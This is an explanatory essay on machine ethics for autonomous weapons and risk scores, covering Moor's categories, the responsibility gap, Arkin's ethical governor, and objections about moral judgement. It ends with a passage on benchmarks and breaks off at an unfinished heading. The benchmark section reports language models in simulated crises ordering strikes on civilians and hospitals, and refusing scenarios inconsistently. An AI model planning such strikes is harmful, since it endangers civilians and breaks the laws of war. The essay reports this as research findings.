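# Whose values should autonomous weapons and algorithmic decision systems embody?

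## What it means to hold a machine to a moral norm

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can behave in morally acceptable ways and how to make them do so. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in 1987. Sustained research began only after 2000, when the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson set out to show that programmers can put ethical principles into a form a computer can use, and that these principles can guide a machine's behavior. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Anderson, Anderson and colleagues recall that most people still thought the idea was science fiction.

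Two kinds of system have since made it a practical matter. The first is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of the Kargu-2, a drone that a United Nations panel on Libya reported may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. The definition of an autonomous weapon also covers simpler devices such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, although Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, prefers to call these automatic, because a fixed stimulus triggers a fixed response without any evaluation of whether to shoot.

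An algorithmic decision system is software whose output decides, or helps an official decide, how a person is treated. A common example is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. A judge may read it before deciding whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

Autonomous weapons and algorithmic decision systems both raise the questions of whether anyone can sensibly hold a machine to a moral norm and whose norm it should be.

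### Conforming, applying, answering

Holding a machine to a moral norm can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, the machine's behaviour conforms to the norm. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles conforms to the ban on attacking civilians as long as only missiles come within its reach, even though nothing in its software represents a civilian. In a more demanding sense, the machine's software contains some version of the norm, such as "do not attack civilians", and applies it by working out whether a particular person is a civilian. In the most demanding sense, the machine can answer for a breach by giving its reasons and taking the blame.

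Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, divide the field in much the same way, into ethically aligned machines, machines capable of ethical reasoning, and machines with moral responsibilities or rights. They do so because the word "ethical" has more than one meaning. A cash machine that steals its users' bank details is unethical. A car with seat belts is aligned with a norm of safety but is in another sense amoral, because it does not reason about safety.

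Applying a norm is also a matter of degree. Cave and colleagues imagine a system that watches a patient through a camera, infers the patient's blood sugar and offers insulin when the level crosses a threshold. The inference is difficult, but the moral part is trivial because a person has already chosen the threshold. A care robot that has to learn when protecting a patient's health justifies overriding the patient's wishes makes some of the moral judgments itself. Most risk scores are closer to the insulin system. The software estimates a probability, and someone else has to decide how high it must be to justify jail.

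### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain, and his classification is the best known in the field.

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount.
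- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and finds a reasonable way through when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for this one: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A full ethical agent makes such judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts that are about something. A normal adult human is the standard case.

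Implicit agents conform to a norm, explicit agents apply it, and only full agents can be held responsible for breaking it. A weapon with a coded no-fire zone around a hospital is an implicit agent, while Ronald Arkin's proposal to write the laws of war into a weapon's software aims to create an explicit one. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents because they would act *from* ethics, whereas a cash machine only acts *according to* it. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree.

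Moor argued that a machine need not be conscious to do this. A chess program plays good chess without consciousness or free will, because all it needs is to get the right information and process it well. Moor took more seriously the objection that computers lack common sense, on which ethics depends heavily. Language models have since greatly weakened that objection. They produce moral judgements, with reasons, about almost any situation a user describes, and Moor's preferred test of competence was persuasive justification. That test has a weakness, because a fluent justification may not describe how the machine reached its decision. Competence also does not settle whether people should use the machine. Moor observed that even if a robot could choose a person's dinner very well, the person could still reasonably want to choose it herself.

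Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. Cave and colleagues drop the word "agent" for a related reason: it brings in disputes about rights and blame that builders of machines need not settle. Their caution is sensible, because an official who calls a risk score an agent comes close to saying that the score made the decision.

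### The responsibility gap

No weapon or risk score now in use can be held responsible for breaking a moral norm. This is usually not a problem, because a person is held responsible instead. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued in five steps that this stops working once machines learn.

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
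2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for its working as specified. If a candle in normal use burns down the house, the user answers for it. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do.
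4. Neither of them, then, has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so some harms will occur for which no person can fairly answer. These harms make up the responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal of money. Some errors are unavoidable when a machine learns this way. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the lowest average waiting time, but it could not have predicted what the lift would do that day.

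Step three is the most open to objection. Developers often finalize a weapon's software or a risk score before release, so it doesn't learn in use. Some unpredictability remains, because nobody can tell from the numbers inside a neural network how it will treat a new case, but less than Matthias's argument assumes. Risk scores more often raise a different problem. A company designs the score, a court system buys it, a clerk enters the data and a judge reads the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how work spread over many people and machines makes it hard to say who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes this problem from a true responsibility gap, using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were at fault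 there, and the difficulty was working out each person's share, whereas in a true gap nobody is at fault.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons as such. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It chose to bomb them, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI makes the decision.

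Sparrow argues that programmers cannot fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience becomes independent of them, as children do of their parents when they grow up. The case for blaming the commanding officer is stronger, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But that comparison works only if the weapon is merely unpredictable. If it really chooses its targets, the officer is blamed for a choice the officer did not make. The machine cannot be blamed either, because blame requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Yet a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Sparrow sees this as the least respect an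 enemy is due, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that an army that cannot meet this requirement should not use the weapon.

Keeping a person in control of firing helps only partly. Sparrow expects the speed of combat and radio jamming to push people out of the decision. Even a pilot who fires personally may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. A judge who uses a risk score is in the same position, making the decision but relying on the score for much of the information behind it.

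Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Sparrow accepted that the fire-and-forget weapons of the time raised no new ethical questions. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, note that the argument applies only to a machine that can choose its own ends but cannot feel pain, and no such machine existed when they wrote. Bellaby similarly distinguishes a weapon that *acts* autonomously, within limits its programmers set, from one that *has* autonomy and could reject those limits. People remain responsible for the first kind even though they cannot step in, which Bellaby counts as a reason against building it. No army would want the second kind, because it would be too unreliable.

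### Taking responsibility in advance

Several replies reject the idea that a person must control an outcome at the moment it happens to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. Few people would excuse her for losing control of the car, because she knowingly took the risk. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon, knowing that such weapons may kill civilians, has also knowingly taken a risk. On this view, responsibility requires that a person caused the harm, acted freely and knew that harm of that kind might follow. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control and cannot be blamed for what they do. The handbook chapter uses a similar case to support the opposite conclusion, since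 most people would blame the officer who gave the child a gun.

This seems right for most of the cases that worry people, since anyone would foresee the killing of civilians. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Himmelreich (2019) gives a narrower reply to Sparrow, granting for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control but arguing that commanders have enough of it.

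Similarly, military law already holds commanders criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates, even without evidence that they shared the subordinates' guilty state of mind. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff (2022) think this doctrine will have to change, because AI weapons challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" systems did not.

Champagne and Tonkens go furthest by proposing that a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, sign a "blank check" as a condition of holding office. She would accept blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons do, even if no one can trace their acts to her. A ship's captain already accepts blame for officers under her command on similar terms. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explores a related idea, in which people authorise a weapon's actions in advance by contract when operations are too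 fast or too slow for ordinary supervision.

The officer's consent answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming her is unfair, but it doesn't settle whether she is guilty. She is like the guarantor of a loan, who must pay if the borrower defaults but has not defaulted herself. Champagne and Tonkens partly admit this when they describe their scheme as scapegoating without the arbitrariness. The scheme may be most useful before any harm is done, because an officer who expects to be punished has a strong reason to test the weapon thoroughly or refuse it. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would consent. If none would, that might be enough to stop the development of such weapons.

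Manufacturers can bear only limited responsibility for what their machines do. According to Sparrow, a clear warning passes responsibility to the buyer, though Matthias adds that a manufacturer who fails to warn of the dangers may still be to blame for selling the product. Champagne and Tonkens report that the American military certifies equipment as fit for service, after which the operator alone is responsible. A legislature could make manufacturers pay for harm without proof of fault. This would compensate victims and might improve products, but it would not identify anyone who had done wrong.

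States are in a similar position but have more money. International law makes a state answerable for what its armed forces do and obliges it to pay compensation for violations, whichever individual was at fault. Matthias also notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A bereaved family might well prefer compensation to a trial, but it would still not have what Sparrow thinks it is owed, which is a person who made the decision and can explain it.

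Human soldiers leave accountability gaps too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave larger ones, since a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no crime either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable, and doubts that the human and machine gaps can be cleanly compared. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who turns down a more precise weapon to stay blameless accepts avoidable deaths. If the weapon really is more precise, this argument makes it hard to justify a ban by the accountability gap alone.

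The handbook chapter also argues that a gap, if one existed, might not matter much, because engineers can repair the system to prevent a repetition and a funeral can affirm the worth of the dead. The point about repairs is sound, though limited, but the one about funerals is weak because the family doesn't learn from a funeral who was responsible or why.

So people must answer for a breach, and it is fairest to hold responsible those who knowingly accepted the risk. But nobody can knowingly accept that responsibility without knowing beforehand what will count as a breach.

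### Distinction and proportionality

For weapons, the most developed account of what counts as a breach is the laws of war, the international law that limits how wars are fought. Two of its rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objects but never on civilians, so a gunner may fire at a tank but not at the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot could bomb an ammunition lorry on an empty road. If the lorry is parked beside a full apartment block, it is still a lawful target, but destroying it cannot justify killing dozens of residents.

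For a machine, distinction is largely a problem of recognition. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Bellaby cites, objected that a drone's sensors might show that something is human but little else. Image recognition has improved greatly since, but it is of little use when nothing visible distinguishes a fighter from a civilian, as when the fighter wears ordinary clothes. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military gain. The two have no common unit, and the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given gain can justify. It is disputed whether written rules can capture that kind of judgement. Even people who agree on the rule may disagree about how many deaths would be justified to destroy one lorry.

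### Where a standard can come from

A normative standard is the set of norms by which people judge a system's behaviour right or wrong. Moral philosophy does not settle which norms to use. Bellaby observes that a weapon's instructions would differ under Kant's absolute duties, the utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits, and the just war tradition. Cave and colleagues see no reason to expect an uncontroversial answer, though they add that societies reach workable compromises through courts, votes, mediation and public consultation. In practice, the standard for a machine can come from five sources.

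- *Law.* A treaty, a statute or a court's ruling sets the norm, and it binds the people who build or use the system.
- *The institution that uses the system.* An army issues rules of engagement, its orders on when its forces may use force in a given mission. A court can adopt a policy on what judges may do with a score.
- *The maker.* A company builds some norms into the product and may write others into the terms of sale.
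- *Public preference.* Researchers or officials ask people what the machine should do, and designers follow the answer.
- *Values called universal.* Human rights are the usual example.

The maker's influence is the easiest to miss. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it err towards false alarms because they judged a missed tumour to be worse. A risk score involves the same kind of choice. Scores that run too high keep people in jail who would have come back to court, and scores that run too low free people who then commit crimes. A programmer can choose how to balance these errors without noticing that the choice is a moral one. Public preference has a different weakness. Susan Leigh Anderson points out that people are not ideal beings, so a machine that copied all their values would copy their faults.

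### Universal acceptance and universal validity

The last item on the list covers two different claims. A value has universal *acceptance* if everyone holds it, and universal *validity* if it binds everyone, whether or not they accept it. A survey could refute a claim of acceptance but not one of validity. A value can have either without the other. Three hundred years ago many societies accepted slavery. If the norm against slavery is universally valid, those societies were wrong, however many people agreed with them. The whole world could also agree on something and be mistaken.

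Legal acceptance is a third kind, since governments give it on behalf of their people. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The 1977 protocol that spells out distinction and proportionality has fewer parties, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Neither fact establishes whether these norms are valid, and philosophers disagree about what could make a human right valid for everyone.

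Relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person, so that no norm binds everyone. Pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict, and that no single ranking settles every conflict. Unlike a relativist, a pluralist can hold that each of these values binds everyone. The Andersons' work is pluralist. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they treat every moral duty as one that a stronger duty can override in a particular case.

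A relativist builder mainly needs to know where the machine will operate, while a pluralist has to decide what it should do when two real duties conflict and time is short. Michael Anderson's answer is that the machine may pick either duty if they are still almost tied when time runs out. That is tolerable in a household robot choosing between charging its battery and fetching a glass of water. For a weapon, someone has to decide beforehand whether it should hold fire when duties are nearly tied.

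## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and the laws of war

The best-known attempt to write the laws of war into a weapon's software is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They demonstrated a prototype in simulation in 2009, with funding from the US Army. The governor is a program that sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It checks every lethal action the robot is about to take and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the robot's orders, which its designers saw as a way to force a second opinion. It does not fly the robot or look for targets. Its name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

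### How the governor reaches a decision

When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor first turns the available data into logical assertions, statements that are either true or false. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give examples such as the target being near a medical facility or inside a kill zone, an area where the mission's orders allow attacks. Identification is rarely certain, so the perception software gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold that someone set before the mission, the statement "target discriminated" counts as true.

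The governor then compares these statements with a set of constraints. Each constraint contains a logical formula, a plain-language explanation and the rule's source. Prohibitions from the laws of war are in long-term memory because they stay the same across missions, and nobody can change them without special two-key permission. The current mission's rules of engagement are in short-term memory. They can add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area, and they also contain obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

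The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Requiring an obligation goes beyond the law, which allows a soldier to attack a lawful target but does not require it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wanted this condition so that whoever sends the robot out knows in advance what it will fire at. They built a companion program that makes the operator accept each obligation in turn and type their name before the mission starts. They offered it as an answer to the responsibility gap.

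If an attack passes both tests, the governor searches for a way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target, rejecting any that would break a prohibition. From the rest, it picks the position with the least expected harm, counting both casualties and damage to buildings. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage for a level 1 target, low damage for level 2, medium for levels 3 and 4, and high for level 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the robot does not fire.

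This search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful position for that weapon but not always the least harmful weapon. It can choose a large bomb that would probably kill one civilian over a small missile that would kill none. That choice is not always wrong, because the missile may be less likely to work. But the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to choose, where feasible, the means that minimise civilian harm, and the prototype does this only in part.

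### One engagement worked through

The following hypothetical case uses invented numbers to show the logic. A drone finds a small enemy convoy inside a kill zone. The software identifies it with 0.9 certainty, above the mission's threshold of 0.8. The target's importance is 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The convoy is first stopped beside a museum, then drives into open country.

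| Check | Beside the museum | In open country |
|---|---|---|
| Is 0.9 at or above 0.8? | Yes, so "target discriminated" is true | Yes, so "target discriminated" is true |
| Is the target near a cultural landmark? | True | False |
| Prohibition: discriminated AND near a landmark | Applies | Does not apply |
| Obligation: engage enemy convoys | Not reached | Applies |
| Search for weapon and position | Not reached | Finds one with low expected harm |
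| Result | Holds fire and reports the reason | Fires |

At a certainty of 0.7, the drone would have held fire in both places and could have moved to get a better view. Above the threshold, however, the rules treat the identification as certain. If the figure of 0.9 is accurate, one in ten such convoys is something else. A threshold of 0.8 allows up to one mistake in five, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

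### The simulated missions

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one mission scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why. Arkin and colleagues took the scenario from a September 2006 Associated Press story about the American military declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

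In another scenario, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and the order to engage convoys applied. The prototype rejected every position from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It chose a release point for a GBU-12 bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The prototype listed a civilian danger area of 20 feet for a Hellfire missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb, but the Hellfire had only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb.

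These missions show that the logic gives the intended result when it starts from correct facts. They do not measure how often it would be right in a real war, because the designers made up the weapon figures and the limits on harm and assumed that the aircraft had identified its targets correctly.

In a later addition to the design, the robot compares the harm each strike caused with the harm it had predicted, and raises a variable called guilt if the result is worse. As guilt rises, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, until at a maximum of 100 it can no longer fire. In one simulated mission, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building when the robot had predicted neither. The two deaths added one point each before scaling, while the underestimate of casualties added 50 and the underestimate of damage 25. Arkin and colleagues call the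 weights arbitrary and stress that the robot feels nothing. Even so, the formula penalizes a bad forecast far more than a death, and it reduces the penalty when the mission is important.

The robot's guilt also rises when an operator criticises it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* supports this part of the design, arguing that military robots are certain to make mistakes and so need to interpret and respond to human blame.

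### The comparison with real soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view where a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information from many sources before it fires. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some.

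For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved respectful treatment, and 17% of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Just 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

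The figures are disturbing, but most measure attitudes, and the mistreatment they record is mainly beatings and damage to property. They do not measure how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on. A robot physically unable to beat anyone would have a perfect record on some of these questions even if it chose targets no better than soldiers do.

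Scholars also disagree about whether "better than soldiers" is the right standard. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* accepts it and relies on the same survey. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that the standard for protecting innocent people is perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. On this view, Arkin's argument works only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that autonomous weapons can be permissible even under just war theory, which does not let benefits to some people simply outweigh the rights of others.

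Sparrow is right that the average soldier's crimes do not excuse anyone else's. But a commander who must send either soldiers or robots is not excusing a crime by choosing the force likely to kill fewer civilians. A more serious problem for Arkin is that the commander could also send soldiers with governors on their weapons, since a governor can only stop an attack and so could be attached to a weapon that a person fires. Arkin and colleagues propose that when an operator is in direct control, the software warn of a likely violation and require a second pull of the trigger. That would give civilians much of the protection Arkin wants without letting a machine choose whom to kill.

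### Recognising a lawful target

The governor depends on the robot's perception software to identify targets correctly. If the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information and permit the attack. Arkin and colleagues admitted that existing technology could not identify targets accurately enough in most situations. They expected it to eventually surpass human ability as sensors, computers and networks improved.

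Sparrow argues that better sensors would solve only part of the problem. A robot with good vision can tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, but in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier separated from his unit is not a lawful target, although he may look exactly like one lying in ambush. The governor's rule for the wounded calls for friendly forces to take them prisoner, but the rule is useless if the robot cannot tell that the man is hurt.

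The most convincing reply is to limit where such weapons operate, and Sparrow largely accepts it. He thinks robots might identify targets more reliably than people do under water, where there are few civilians, or when the targets are aircraft and tanks, which have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. Recognising surrender would still be difficult in these cases. He doubts that robots could lawfully fight insurgents in a city for the foreseeable future, so the limit would exclude many of the wars that Arkin's survey and scenarios come from.

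Another reply is that the robot could ask a person whenever it is unsure. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive to armies. He also argues that recognising a difficult moral question takes as much judgement as answering it. This second point is true of moral doubt but less so of doubt about a target's identity, because software can put the probability that an object is a tank at only 0.6 without understanding ethics.

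### How much harm a target is worth

Even with perfect identification, someone has to decide how many civilian deaths a target can justify. The prototype's designers made this decision in a table that matches a target's importance with the collateral damage allowed. They called the table's values purely hypothetical, and an official would have to replace them in a real weapon. For a target at level 5, the table allows even high collateral damage, the top category, and sets no upper limit, although proportionality exempts no target from such a limit, however important.

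A target's importance can also change. Sparrow points out that it depends on what else could achieve the same result, whether another chance will come and how the enemy will respond. A bridge, for example, may matter much less after the enemy has crossed it. Sparrow thinks that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could make such assessments.

Defenders of the governor can answer that armies already use numbers of this kind. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapts one from military doctrine, the non-combatant casualty value, to measure how much civilian harm a decision-maker will tolerate. When the number is written into software, lawyers can also inspect it before the attack, which they cannot do with a pilot's private sense of what is excessive. But the number can go out of date during a mission, and an operator may accept it without thinking.

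The laws of war have a better claim to universal acceptance than most standards, but they supply only some of the governor's prohibitions. The obligations to fire, the certainty threshold and the limits on harm come from one army's orders. Two armies could therefore load the same treaty rules into identical drones and get different results. One drone might hold fire to spare a taxi beside a convoy, while the other bombed the convoy.

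Arkin and colleagues also describe an override that would let an army set the law aside. Two authorised people could make the robot fire despite a prohibition, and military lawyers and international authorities would be notified automatically. The override reflects the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders may break the rules of war when catastrophe is imminent. But Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

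### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post on their paper, sets out the first part of the objection as a short argument.

1. To exercise moral judgement, an autonomous weapon would need that judgement in codified form, as a complete list of principles.
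2. Nobody can codify moral judgement in this way.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The main support for the second premise comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however subtle a set of moral rules is, a case will eventually arise where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues do not need Dancy's stronger claim. They note that many utilitarians and Kantians, who accept general principles, agree that applying them takes judgement that the principles do not contain.

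The governor's rule about landmarks, for example, is worded as a ban on attacking cultural property, but its formula blocks an attack on any identified target *near* cultural property. Someone on the team made that change and had to decide what counts as near. The stricter version protects cemeteries better, but it also lets fighters avoid attack by gathering in one.

Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first premise, arguing that a programmer does not have to list the principles because a machine can learn from a large set of examples, as a child does to some extent. The post also argues that a machine without moral judgement might still be the better choice. If a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and the machine does so only 5% of the time, choosing the soldier for his judgement would be hard to justify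 to the additional civilians who would die.

Arkin can also reply that a weapon needs to obey only the law, which states have already written down, rather than the whole of morality. This works well for the ban on attacking hospitals, where the remaining judgement is mostly about what counts as a hospital, but badly for proportionality. The written rule on proportionality depends on the word "excessive" and leaves whoever applies it to judge what is excessive.

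### Acting for the right reasons

The second part of the objection applies even to a machine that always picks the right target. Purves and colleagues argue that such a machine would still not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who follows every order and rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons for them, and to a racist who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain race. Many people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they killed only lawful targets. On this view, a machine is like the sociopath because it cannot treat anything as a reason. The argument draws on the just war tradition, which requires a right intention as well as a right act.

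*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that the comparison assumes ideal soldiers. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may act from hatred or revenge, so a weapon that cannot act for any wrong reason is preferable. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both parts of the objection and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow considers another answer, that the weapon is only a means by which the people who send it kill. Their reasons would then be the ones that matter, as they are when soldiers fire an artillery shell.

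That answer fits the governor well, since an officer approves each obligation to fire before the mission. It fits less well when the machine's choice surprises the officer. Purves and colleagues also claim less than their examples suggest. They think the lack of right reasons counts against autonomous weapons but could be outweighed if the weapons saved enough lives, and they accept that a landmine able to spare civilians would be better than an ordinary one. So their objection cannot support a complete ban by itself. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Skerker, in which the three acknowledge that critics have found it difficult to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally different from being killed by a person. One attempted explanation is that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

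### Language models and the laws of war

Arkin's team wrote every rule by hand. A language model, by contrast, learns from huge amounts of text, including legal texts and accounts of past wars, and can discuss situations that no programmer foresaw. Researchers have tested whether the attacks such models plan comply with the laws of war.

Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 made decisions for the countries involved. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models' decisions also allowed more harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use, but the gap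 between them still matters because an army's choice of model affects how much civilian harm its plans allow.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with countries and places disguised. Each model recommended a course of action, which three language models graded by majority vote, using legal checklists written by three experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations where a violation was possible, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. The three small models, which can run on a laptop, complied in between 31% and 38.5%. All three graders were also among the models tested, which may have raised their own scores. Developers have since released stronger models.

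Most violations happened because a model failed to identify that a legal rule applied. Small models approved strikes on hospitals with no sign of identifying them as protected. The largest models rarely made such mistakes and more often misjudged proportionality. Across all nine models, disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27%. Refusals did not reliably indicate compliance with the law. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

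These results weaken the claim that a machine needs a complete list of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised about 90% of the legal constraints in the scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.5%, although all three had learned from text rather than a hand-written list. The results do not settle whether machines can judge proportionality. The experts could grade it only by turning it into a checklist based on past cases, so a high score means that a model agrees with the checklist. Arkin's comparison also remains untested, because a score of 92% means little unless we know how officers would do on the same scenarios. And a model that gives sound legal reasons for a strike may not have chosen the strike because of them, so the results do not answer the objection about right reasons.

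A designer could combine the two approaches by having a language model describe the scene and a governor apply fixed prohibitions to the description. The prohibitions would then hold even if the model recommended breaking them. But a governor cannot protect a hospital that the model's description leaves out, and failing to notice things is the most common fault Li and colleagues found.

Hardware limits make this worse, because a weapon that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre and would have to carry a small one. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to run faster, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and decisions still took 17 to 20 seconds on average, longer than the five seconds they allowed for combat.

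## REBAR, a benchmark built on the Pentagon's ethical principles

Arkin's governor put the laws of war inside a weapon's software, whereas REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, tests how finished drones and other autonomous machines behave. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the software company Kitware and several partners published it in May 2026. It measures the machines against five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted for its own use of AI, so the institution that would use the weapon also supplies the values.

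### The ASIMOV programme

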